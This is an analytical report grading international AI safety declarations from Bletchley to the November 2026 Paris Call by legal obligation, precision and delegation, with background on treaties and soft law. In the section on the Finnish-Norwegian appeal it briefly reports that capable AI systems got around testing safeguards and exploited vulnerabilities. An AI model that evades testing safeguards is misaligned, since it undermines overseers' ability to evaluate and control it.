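# Leaders' declarations on AI safety: how binding, precise and monitored they are, and what they change

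## What is a leaders' declaration on AI, and how would we know that it worked?

A leaders' declaration on AI is a text in which heads of state or government, or their ministers, set out shared views or promises about artificial intelligence without making a treaty. Governments have issued such texts on AI safety since November 2023, when Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The main texts and meetings are few enough to list:

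- November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain.
- May 2024: the Seoul Declaration, from the second summit, in South Korea.
- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- February 2025: the Paris statement, from the AI Action Summit in France.
- February 2026: the New Delhi declaration, from the AI Impact Summit in India.
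- September and November 2026: Presidents Donald Trump and Xi, at two meetings where they discussed AI.
- November 2026: the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed together.

None of these declarations is a treaty, so a government that ignores one breaks no law. Why, then, would anyone expect them to matter, and how could an outsider tell if they did?

### What makes a text law

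Diplomats use many names for the documents they publish, and they choose among them more by custom than by law. A communiqué is a record that a group of governments issues at the end of a meeting, and it usually covers the whole agenda. A declaration tends to keep to one subject and sound more solemn. When two governments agree on a text and both publish it, they usually call it a joint statement. A fact sheet is weaker evidence of a deal, because one government writes it alone and the other may publish a different account. A treaty, by contrast, creates duties under international law for the states that join it.

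Whether a text is a treaty depends on whether the parties intended to be bound, not on its title. *The Paris Climate Change Agreement* (Bodansky 2016) quotes the standard definition from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets the rules for other treaties. It defines a treaty as a written international agreement between states, governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". American constitutional lawyers use the word more narrowly, for agreements that go to the Senate for approval.

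American officials have a written test for whether a text is an international agreement, in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023). The parties must intend their undertaking to bind them in law. A text meant to carry only political or moral weight is not an international agreement. The rules' example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the two sides of the Cold War set out principles on borders and human rights. The State Department's Legal Adviser, or one of the Adviser's deputies or assistants, decides by looking at the substance of the text and gives its form only a little weight.

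Vague wording is usually evidence that states did not intend to be legally bound. The example in the American rules is a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system", which is too vague for anyone to tell whether a state has kept it. But a vague commitment is still binding if the states intended it to be. Articles 55 and 56 of the United Nations Charter are about as general as the American example, yet they bind the members because the members meant them to.

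The same rules apply to the one-sided fact sheet. A president's promise of money to earthquake victims in another country may be important, and a one-sided promise can occasionally bind the state that makes it, but it is not an international agreement because there is no second party. Officials still have to check whether a statement that looks one-sided is half of a larger bargain. An oral arrangement that meets the test also counts as an agreement, and the agency that made it must then write it down. So when two presidents talk and only one side's account mentions a promise, they may still have made a binding agreement, but this is very hard to show without a joint text.

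Governments sometimes prefer to leave their intentions unclear. Schachter (1977), in *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, recalls that readers drew opposite conclusions about what the Allied leaders had meant at the wartime conferences in Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam, and sees "a calculated ambiguity" in these cases. Even at Helsinki, the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to a line stating that the Final Act was not a treaty or agreement of the kind that states register with the United Nations.

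The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that clarifies and develops international law, is now trying to define these texts. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, reported the provisional wording in June as chair of the drafting committee. It covers any written agreement among states or international organisations that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. The drafters included "as such" to allow for indirect effects. For instance, a non-binding text can help show how states understand a treaty they have already joined, and it can bind a participant under that participant's domestic law.

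The Commission's draft leaves out private entities, so it does not cover a pledge that a company makes at a leaders' summit. The Commission's special rapporteur, Mathias Forteau, wanted the draft to deal with documents that contain commitments, rather than every political text that states agree on. A declaration that only records shared worries about AI would therefore be a doubtful case. The Commission also speaks of non-binding "agreements", while in the American rules an "international agreement" is binding by definition. The drafting committee knew of such clashes and added a paragraph to say that its usage does not affect anyone else's.

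A text that isn't binding in international law can still create duties under domestic law. American agencies must report non-binding instruments to Congress, and the government must publish them, if they could have a significant impact on foreign policy. But the Code of Federal Regulations makes wide exceptions. Texts from the regular work of the United Nations, the G20 and similar groupings generally do not go to Congress if they become public within 30 days, and neither do records of the general outcomes of meetings between senior officials. The defence department and the intelligence agencies are exempt for instruments they make under their own authority. Summit declarations on AI, which the hosts usually publish at once, probably fall under these exceptions most of the time.

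### Soft law, and a treaty for contrast

Lawyers classify most of this material as soft law. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* defines soft law as non-binding norms, principles and guidelines that aim to influence behaviour without direct legal enforcement. AI examples include the principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024; UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics; and the G7's code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Villalobos and Maas's *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* also classifies the Bletchley and Seoul declarations as soft law.

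Some writers use "soft law" in a broader sense, which is more useful here. A norm can be soft because it does not bind, because it is too vague to apply, or because nobody outside has any say over it. A norm can be soft in one of these ways but not in another. UNESCO's recommendation is not binding, but as Pasqua notes, it calls for periodic reports from member states on what they have done, which is more supervision than some treaties have. Soft law carries no penalty, so states and companies comply out of concern for their reputation or because the public is watching. Where the commercial or political pressure is strong, they may not comply.

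Leaders' declarations contrast with the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a full treaty that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of European states and is separate from the European Union. Many of the convention's articles begin with "Each Party shall". Each party must adopt or maintain measures to protect human rights, to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems, and to give people a way to complain. It must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, and report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

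The convention is binding, but its scope is limited. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore mostly not apply to a laboratory training a frontier model it has not released. Each government may either apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures".

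The convention does not bind anyone yet either. By signing a treaty, a state signals that it intends to join and takes on little more than a duty not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. The treaty's obligations apply to the state only once it has ratified, often after a vote in parliament, and the treaty has entered into force. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan but not China or India. Only the European Union had ratified, on 15 May 2026, and the entry gave no date for the treaty's entry into force.

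The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The European Union has ratified it but is not a member of the Council, so at least four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from members. Had all four arrived in the first week of December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027. A Council of Europe leaflet nevertheless uses the phrase "A global framework in place", although it also lists only one ratification.

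More than two years after the ceremony in Vilnius, the binding text on AI has put no more duties into force than the Bletchley Declaration. That could change quickly, but it is a reason to judge texts by what governments do after signing them as well as by their legal form.

### Compliance is not the same as effect

Suppose that ten states sign a declaration promising to test powerful AI models before release, and a year later nine of them are testing. Suppose also that eight of those nine already had testing programmes under way or firmly planned, and would have gone ahead without the declaration.

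Compliance is the match between what the signatories promised and what they did, whatever the cause. Here nine of the ten states tested, so compliance is 90%. Behaviour change is the difference between what the signatories did and what they would have done without the promise. Eight of the nine states would have tested anyway, so the declaration changed the conduct of one state.

The two measures can also give opposite results. In a second hypothetical declaration, ten states promise something none of them would otherwise have done, such as holding back a model until an outside body has examined it, but only four keep the promise.

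| Invented example | Signed | Kept the promise | Would have done so anyway | Compliance | Behaviour change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | 10 | 9 | 8 | 90% | 1 state |
| Hold models back for outside examination | 10 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 4 states |

The second declaration fails if judged by compliance, since six states breached it, but it had four times as much effect as the first. A government can get a good compliance record by promising only what it already does, so a high compliance rate may reflect how easy the promise was more than how much influence it had.

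If ten other states did not sign, and two of them test their models, an analyst who compares the groups will find 90% testing among signatories and 20% among the rest. From that gap of 70 percentage points, the analyst might conclude that the declaration led seven states to test, but the true figure is still one. The gap is mostly a selection effect, a false appearance of influence that arises when those who sign had already meant to act. The eight states with testing programmes signed because signing required no change from them, and many of the non-signatories stayed out because they did not want to test.

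Some of the evidence for soft law on AI is open to this objection. Pasqua reports that the OECD's policy observatory lists more than 900 national AI policies and initiatives, across more than 80 countries, in line with the OECD principles. This figure only counts matches. The principles are broad and mostly uncontroversial, and a government writing an AI strategy in 2021 would probably have endorsed transparency and accountability anyway. Pasqua also points out that national strategies cite the principles. This is better evidence because it shows that officials had read them, though a strategy can cite the principles without being influenced by them.

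Treaties have the same problem. When the European Union ratified the Council of Europe's convention, it attached a declaration, reproduced by Overheid.nl, that it would apply the convention to private companies through its own AI Act. The Act dates from 13 June 2024, twelve weeks before the convention opened for signature, so the first party to ratify already had its main law on that point. Officials worked on the two texts in overlapping years, so the convention may still have influenced the Act. But this is the pattern a selection effect would produce, because the party with the least left to change joined first.

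Behaviour change is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a state would have done without its promise. The figure of eight in the example was an assumption. For real declarations, researchers have to estimate that figure, and the estimates vary in quality. A summit almost certainly had little effect on a programme that a government had already announced and funded. The case for influence is much stronger if a government reverses a settled policy soon after signing, while similar governments that did not sign carry on as before. It is stronger still if the government's officials named the promise as the reason at the time.

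## How are obligation, precision and delegation measured?

Two non-binding declarations can differ a great deal, so it isn't enough to know that a text does not bind. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe international arrangements by three features, which together they call legalization:

- Obligation means that a rule or commitment binds a state in law, so that others can judge its conduct by the rules and procedures of international law.
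- Precision means that the rules define unambiguously what conduct they require, allow or forbid.
- Delegation means that states have given a third party authority to carry out, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes, and possibly to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation are matters of degree, and each can vary without the others. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to an outside body. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 isn't binding and delegates little, yet it is moderately precise. Abbott and colleagues concede that none of the three can be fully measured, but they list indicators for each, ordered from high to low.

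### The indicators

The highest level of obligation is an unconditional duty in a text clearly meant as law, such as the rule in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that a mission's archives are "inviolable at any time and wherever they may be". Political treaties rank next, because they are formally binding but everyone expects states to drop them if their interests change. Binding promises with a way out rank below those. The United Nations climate convention requires parties to act on greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and only that party can judge whether they have. Duties worded only as encouragement are weaker still, such as the requirement in the articles of the International Monetary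 Fund that members "endeavor" to adopt certain economic policies.

Texts at the two lowest levels are not legally binding. The higher of the two covers recommendations, guidelines, and declarations from bodies with no power to legislate, such as the UN General Assembly. The lowest covers texts that expressly deny any legal intent, such as a 1992 text on forests whose title begins "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles".

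A state that breaks a binding promise and harms another state owes it reparation, and the injured state may retaliate in proportion. If the promise was not binding, the injured state can protest and apply political pressure, but it has no legal claim. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether the distinction makes much difference in practice, but they point out that states choose their wording with great care, which suggests that states think it does.

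A text is more precise when it leaves less room for reasonable disagreement. The most precise texts leave only narrow questions of interpretation. Texts at the next level leave substantial but limited questions open, and those at the level below leave broad areas to each state's discretion. Next come what lawyers call standards, which have meaning only when someone applies them to a particular case. "Do not drive recklessly" is a standard, while "do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is a rule. At the lowest level, nobody can tell whether a state has complied. The labour agreement that accompanied the North American Free Trade Agreement comes close, since it requires the parties to "provide for high labor standards".

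Vague wording matters more in international rules than in domestic law. The main American antitrust law bans "conspiracies in restraint of trade", and the courts have worked out over many cases what that covers. Courts seldom interpret international rules, so governments usually decide for themselves what a vague rule requires.

Delegation is measured on two scales, each running from strongest to weakest. The scale for settling disputes starts with courts that issue binding rulings and hear private parties directly, followed by courts with limited jurisdiction, binding arbitration, non-binding arbitration, mediation, organised bargaining and plain political bargaining. The scale for making and carrying out rules starts with binding regulations and central enforcement. Technical standards that help states coordinate are in the middle, followed by public monitoring, confidential monitoring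 and, at the bottom, a forum where states can negotiate.

### Eight combinations

Abbott and colleagues simplify obligation, precision and delegation to high or low and give examples of all eight combinations, ordered roughly from most to least legalized.

| Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property |
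| High | Low | High | Early European competition law |
| High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol; US–Soviet arms control treaties |
| Low | High | High (moderate) | Agenda 21, a 1992 plan on environment and development |
| High | Low | Low | Vienna Convention on the ozone layer |
| Low | Low | High (moderate) | World Bank |
| Low | High | Low | Helsinki Final Act |
| Low | Low | Low | Group of 7; balance of power |

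Abbott and colleagues rank arrangements by how legalized they are, giving most weight to obligation, then to delegation, and least to precision. They warn against reading the ranking strictly. For example, they think a precise text like the Helsinki Final Act may be more legalized than a vague mandate carried out by an official with modest powers, although their table places the Act lower.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set binding, detailed rules on substances that deplete the ozone layer, but gave no outside body significant authority over how states carried them out. Its parties later developed a system for reviewing compliance, so a delegation grade from 1987 would now be too low. Using only two grades creates a different problem. The Helsinki Final Act's precision is marked as high in the table, but it is described as moderate in the article's text.

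The Group of 7, a club of rich democracies whose leaders meet every year, is in the lowest row. Bradley and Kelley (2008) take a similar view in *The Concept of International Delegation*, where they write that its summits involve "at most a minimal delegation". The leaders may reach agreements when they meet, but they have not given the group any authority in advance. AI summits have much the same form, so a declaration from one of them belongs in the lowest row unless the leaders make a precise promise or give some body a role.

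A non-binding declaration can't easily reach the highest level of delegation. Abbott and colleagues find that real judicial power almost never goes with weak legal obligation, which is why the table qualifies two of its "high" grades as moderate. The bodies in those two rows do administrative or operational work, such as running programmes. The article says little about the cause, but a likely explanation is that a state cannot bring a legal claim or seek a legal remedy under a non-binding text, so a court would have nothing to rule on. A government that wants to stay free to change its mind also has little reason to let an outsider decide for it.

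### Why the definition omits effects and stringency

None of the indicators measures compliance, which Abbott and colleagues left out on purpose. If a text counted as highly legalized only when states complied with it, nobody could test whether legalization improves compliance, because the answer would be yes by definition.

Obligation, precision and delegation also leave out stringency, meaning how much a rule demands. A conference declaration and a binding treaty can contain the same promise but differ greatly in legalization. A treaty that required each government to test one AI model every ten years, and let a court enforce this, would be high on all three measures but require almost nothing.

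A precise rule can be less stringent than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A speed limit of 55 would not slow them, but the instruction "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40, if they take it to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed.

The legal form of the Council of Europe's AI convention is a poor guide to its content. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds no duty in it that is specific to general-purpose models, so the eight jurisdictions in the study that negotiated or signed the convention took on no such duty by doing so. Once the convention is in force, its firmest articles would merit a high grade for obligation, but that grade would not show how the convention treats the models that worry leaders at AI summits.

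A high grade for obligation, precision or delegation does not mean that an institution is better. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of the journal issue in which the framework appeared, Goldstein, Kahler and colleagues (2000) state that they do not regard more legalized institutions as superior and find the softer forms just as interesting.

### What counts as delegation

Bradley and Kelley define international delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to make decisions or take actions. These decisions or actions need not be binding. The body can be made up of the states themselves, as with a conference of the parties to a treaty, or it can be a private organisation if states have given it the task.

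This definition excludes campaign groups that track whether governments keep their AI promises, because no state gave them the authority. A government asking its own national institute to test models isn't international delegation either, because only one state is involved.

Bradley and Kelley list eight kinds of authority. States can let a body make laws, write the detailed regulations under them, judge disputes, check and enforce compliance, propose what states should discuss, study a problem and advise on it, carry out programmes, or hand some of its authority to another body. Each kind can be strong or weak. Monitoring, for instance, ranges from voluntary reports to mandatory inspections on a state's territory. Research and advice are never binding, but they can be a large and permanent task. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has assessed existing research and set out options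 for governments since 1988.

Bradley and Kelley also show that, other things being equal, states delegate less when they write a precise mandate, because it leaves the body less room to act on its own judgement. The UN Security Council has very wide authority partly because it may act whenever it finds a "threat to the peace", and the Council itself decides what that means. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the 1998 conference that created the International Criminal Court, where the United States pressed for a precise definition of every offence because it wanted to avoid a broad delegation.

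The Court's authority ended up fairly precise, but Bradley and Kelley still rate the delegation as high, partly because of its subject matter, since the Court can imprison people. A precise mandate can even strengthen a body by giving it the exclusive right to deal with a subject.

Simply adding a text's precision to its delegation is therefore a poor way to measure its strength, because a text can be precise about what a government must do or about what a monitor may do. For this reason, the precision grades below apply only to what the signatories promise to do themselves.

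### A scoring rule for AI declarations

Abbott and colleagues think it is difficult to compare the precision of different wordings "except in a gross sense", so a scale of precision can have about three grades at most.

| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Not legally binding | Legally binding, but conditional, merely hortatory or easy to escape | Legally binding and unconditional |
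| Precision | Readers could not say what would break the promise | Readers would agree about extreme cases only | Two readers would agree whether a signatory complied |
| Delegation | No third party, or only a forum for talks | A body gathers information, monitors or publishes | A body can decide |

A consultative body that only helps governments bargain counts as low delegation. An arbitrator whose opinion the parties may reject counts as moderate. A court with binding judgments counts as high even if it cannot enforce them. The International Court of Justice, for example, relies on the Security Council to enforce its judgments, and according to Bradley and Kelley, the Council had never enforced one as of 2008. Different promises in the same declaration can have different grades, since one may be a general hope and another a task with a date.

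The scale for obligation can't separate the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration and China's Shanghai Declaration of 2024, because all three are low on obligation. *Physical AI* (2026) likewise counts the Shanghai Declaration as non-binding. Abbott and colleagues distinguish recommendations from texts that deny legal intent, but they don't distinguish strong promises from weak ones within a non-binding text. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) describe a related problem, which is that the usual definition of soft law leaves it unclear where soft law ends and no obligation begins. A leader's promise in a speech could fall on either side.

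For non-binding texts, recording the main verb therefore helps too. A government that "recognises" something states a view. One that "intends" to act announces a plan, which it can revise without going back on its word. One that "commits" to act makes a promise that others can later hold it to. This distinction is added here to compare AI declarations. It is not part of the published framework and doesn't change a text's legal position.

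The table below illustrates the grades with versions of an invented promise to test AI models. The versions listed under each feature differ mainly in that feature.

| Feature | Grade | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Low, "recognise" | We recognise the value of testing frontier models before release. |
| | Low, "intend" | We intend to test frontier models before release. |
| | Low, "commit" | We commit to test frontier models before release. |
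| | Moderate | In a treaty: Each Party shall endeavour to test frontier models before release, as its circumstances allow. |
| | High | In a treaty: Each Party shall test frontier models before release. |
| Precision | Low | We commit to a responsible approach to testing. |
| | Moderate | We commit to test frontier models for severe risks before release. |
| | High | We commit to run the tests in the annex on every model on the attached list, and to publish the results 30 days before release. |
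| Delegation | Low | We will discuss our testing at the next summit. |
| | Moderate | We will send our results to a joint secretariat, which will publish a yearly list of untested models. |
| | High | A joint panel will decide whether the tests are adequate, and its decision will bind us. |

Under the moderately precise wording, a government that ran no tests has clearly broken its promise. But if it tested three of five models, and only for their ability to help with cyberattacks, its ministers could claim that those were the only frontier models and that cyberattacks were the only severe risk. Critics could dispute both claims, and the text would not settle the argument. Under the highly precise wording, anyone could check the published results against the list and the annex.

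The wording in the last row of the table would be out of place in a declaration, and it deserves a high grade only in a treaty or another binding agreement. If the text as a whole is not legally binding, a government could ignore the panel without breaking the law, so the panel would in effect only be giving advice.

### Is the framework too narrow?

Finnemore and Toope (2001), in *Alternatives to "Legalization"*, call the definition "unnecessarily narrow". They think it captures only the formal side of law, meaning treaties, courts and agencies, and suggest "legal bureaucratization" as a more accurate name. The most obvious omission is customary law, which grows out of the regular practice of states. For example, custom shapes the law of self-defence alongside the UN Charter.

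Finnemore and Toope also doubt that precision and delegation make law work. Courts and governments often settle maritime boundaries by "equity", a very imprecise idea, and states generally respect the results. Outside Europe, human rights law operates without any compulsory court. The features may even undermine each other, since states that fear detailed, inflexible rules may refuse to join. Finnemore and Toope draw support from a study by Ellen Lutz and Kathryn Sikkink in the same journal issue as the framework. It compared three areas of human rights law in Latin America and found that compliance was worst on torture, the most legalized area, and best on democratic government, the least legalized.

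Finnemore and Toope's most serious criticism is that Abbott and colleagues' account of legal obligation is circular. It describes obligation by its effect, which is that the procedures and arguments of international law apply, but does not explain why a state would feel bound. Finnemore and Toope explain this by legitimacy, arguing that governments are more likely to feel bound by rules that they helped to write and that are clear, public, stable and possible to follow.

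*Response to Finnemore and Toope* (2001), by the editors of the journal issue, argues mainly that Finnemore and Toope do not offer a definition that is both broader and coherent. It also maintains that the editors' approach did deal with process and change, and calls for research that would test the critics' claims fairly.

The editors' argument is stronger for grading AI declarations, because a reader can see in a text whether it is binding, what it requires and whether it names a monitor, but can't see how strongly officials feel bound. Leaving out custom probably makes little difference too, because the declarations date only from 2023 and states have had little time to form settled practices around them.

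The point about participation is harder to dismiss. A declaration that a host government wrote alone and handed to its guests to sign would get the same grades as an identically worded one that the signatories had argued over line by line. Finnemore and Toope would expect governments to take the jointly written one more seriously, and they may well be right.

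## How binding, precise and monitored are the multilateral AI declarations?

Every multilateral AI declaration issued since 2023 scores low on obligation because none is a treaty. The declarations differ in precision, delegation, and the strength of the verbs governments agreed to.

The grades in the table are based on each text's strongest operative clause, the one that sets signatories the clearest task. This is generous, since most sentences in these texts are weaker. REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) is a series of summits that began in The Hague in 2023.

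| Text | Signatories (notable absentees) | Strongest operative clause | Verb | Date | Third party | Obligation, precision, delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima principles and code, October 2023 | Seven countries and the EU (China is not a member) | Companies should test advanced models and report on them publicly | Call on | None | OECD, on monitoring | Low, low, moderate |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China (Russia) | Support an international network of safety research | Resolve | Next meeting in 2024 | None | Low, low, low |
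| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (China) | Promote cooperation between AI safety institutes | Strive | None | None | Low, low, low |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU (China) | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk | Aim | Before the French summit of February 2025 | None | Low, moderate, low |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | More than 60 countries, including China and India (US, Britain) | Make AI safe, secure and trustworthy, among other priorities | Affirm | Follow-up meetings in 2025 | None | Low, low, low |
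| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations, including the US and China | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI resources and tools | Note | None | None | Low, low, low |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies (US, China, Google, Meta) | Developers install mechanisms to shut down their models | Commit | None | None with a joint mandate | Low, moderate, low |
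| Political Declaration on military AI, November 2023 | More than 50 countries, including the US (China, Russia) | Apply a list of measures, including rigorous testing | Will | None | None | Low, moderate, low |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | About 60 countries, including the US (China) | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Stress | None | None | Low, low, low |
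| REAIM declaration, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending (US, China) | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons | Affirm | None | None | Low, low, low |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The Bletchley Declaration mostly records shared concerns. Its best-known line is that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". It was remarkable in 2023 for the United States and China to sign that together, but the line is a statement of opinion, which a government can't break. In the most concrete undertaking, the governments "resolve to support" an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. Sending one official to one workshop would arguably satisfy this. The governments also set out an agenda of building domestic safety policies, while accepting that approaches may differ with national circumstances. The precision is low because a country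 that did nothing could argue that its circumstances required nothing.

Delegation at Bletchley is harder to grade. The declaration itself gets a low grade because it gives nobody a task. But the summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which the British hosts announced in a separate statement. A panel that assesses evidence for governments has a real if modest role, so someone grading all the summit's results could reasonably rate delegation as moderate.

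In the Seoul Declaration, one of two texts issued a day apart in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union backed efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models. The leaders also said they would "strive" to promote cooperation between the institutes. Each institute answers to its own government, so the network would be a third party only if the governments jointly gave it a task, which they didn't do in this declaration.

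The ministers who met the next day were more specific. They aimed to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. No other civilian text in the table sets a task with a deadline. The text earns a moderate grade for precision because the ministers would clearly have missed their aim if the summit had opened with no proposals. A stricter reader could still grade it low, because the ministers didn't specify what a proposal had to contain, and a short discussion paper might have counted.

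The Paris statement of February 2025 returned to general language. The official French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), opens by mentioning participants from more than 100 countries, but the news site Tech Monitor counted more than 60 that endorsed the statement. China and India are on the list of signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada published.

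According to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, one of the declaration's priorities was ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". It gives no test for any of these qualities. At the end, the signatories look forward to following up on their commitments at several meetings, including the 2025 AI for Good summit. These meetings are only forums for talks, so delegation is low too.

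Vague wording may have been one reason Britain did not sign the Paris declaration, even though vagueness is supposed to make a text easier to sign by leaving signatories with little to lose. According to Tech Monitor, Britain said the text was not clear enough about global governance and also cited national security. Britain may also have been reluctant to sign without the United States, so the lack of clarity may not have been the decisive reason.

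A year later, the United States, China and Britain all endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It has seven pillars, which the drafters called "chakras", including one on democratising AI resources. Its initiatives are voluntary, and it scores low on binding force, precision and monitoring. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), an independent think tank, made a similar point about constraint in a newsletter titled *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

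Among the civilian texts, the two with the most signatories are also among the vaguest. Hosts may loosen the wording to get more signatories, or a summit on "impact" may focus less on frontier models than one on safety. The Seoul Declaration is a reason not to read too much into this pattern, because it had only eleven participants, all on friendly terms, yet is hardly more precise than the Bletchley Declaration.

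### The Hiroshima texts

In October 2023 the G7 adopted principles for organisations that develop advanced AI, and a longer code of conduct. Governments agreed on the texts, but companies are meant to carry out most of the measures. The code is moderately precise as guidance to companies. Under the code, for example, companies should publish a transparency report for each significant new release, so a company that launched a major model without one would clearly fall short.

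The governments themselves committed to much less. They "call on" organisations to follow the code and leave each jurisdiction free to apply it in its own way. The precision grade is low because it covers only what the signatories promise to do. The moderate grade reflects how clear the code is to a company's compliance staff.

Hiroshima is the only entry graded moderate for delegation. The G7 promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD and others, and in 2025 the OECD opened a system through which companies can report how they apply the code. The right grade was low when the leaders adopted the texts, because this was still a plan. Anyone who thinks voluntary company reports are too weak to count as monitoring would still grade it low.

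### Who signed the Paris Call

The Paris Call came seven weeks after a more demanding text. On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. Their appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions recent cases in which capable AI systems got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

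Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined the call at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later the count was 21 countries and the European Commission, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The leaders want mandatory testing of frontier models and possibly an international oversight body. The text does not create such a body, so it too is low on delegation.

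France was not among the first signatories (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). President Emmanuel Macron instead held a meeting on 9 November, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Around 50 people took part, many by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists among them the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

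Governments have published different lists of the Paris declaration's signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society signatories, with a note that the text remains open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine countries.

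The Dutch list has nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one, and neither government gives a reason. The Dutch list also leaves out civil society. Press reports of six countries and ten companies match the Canadian page. The table above uses the Dutch list, as of 10 November 2026.

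Britain probably joined late. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office on the evening of the meeting, describes what Andy Burnham told the other leaders about Britain's AI Security Institute and its plans for the G20, but doesn't mention a signature. But the Dutch page gives 9 November as the signing date for everyone.

The wording varies slightly between copies. In the Canadian copy, the participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The host's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch copy also list verification. The Canadian page is probably a slightly earlier draft. The extra word doesn't change the scores, because no later clause sets out how verification would work.

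### The Paris Call, clause by clause

The Paris Call uses firmer verbs than any earlier summit text. Its signatories "commit" several times, whereas those at Bletchley "resolve" and those in Seoul "strive". But its clauses vary greatly in precision.

| Undertaking | Who makes it | Verb | Precision | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Everyone | Are committed to | Low | No deadline, lead body or minimum content |
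| Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared repository | Everyone | Agree | Moderate | Each publisher can decide what is sensitive |
| Ensure compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Everyone | Commit | Moderate where standards exist, otherwise low | A country may have no standards |
| Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | Developers | Commit | Moderate | No required audience or level of detail |
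| Support evaluation by independent outsiders | Developers | Commit | Low | "Where appropriate" |
| Install mechanisms to shut models down | Developers | Commit | Moderate | "Within their control" |
| Explore a cooperation mechanism for incidents | Everyone | Recognise the value | Low | Nobody has promised to explore it |
| Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Governments | Commit | Moderate | No deadline |

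Developers commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use". This commitment is fairly precise, since most readers would agree that a developer with no way to stop its own model had broken it. It also covers models that a company has not yet released, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out.

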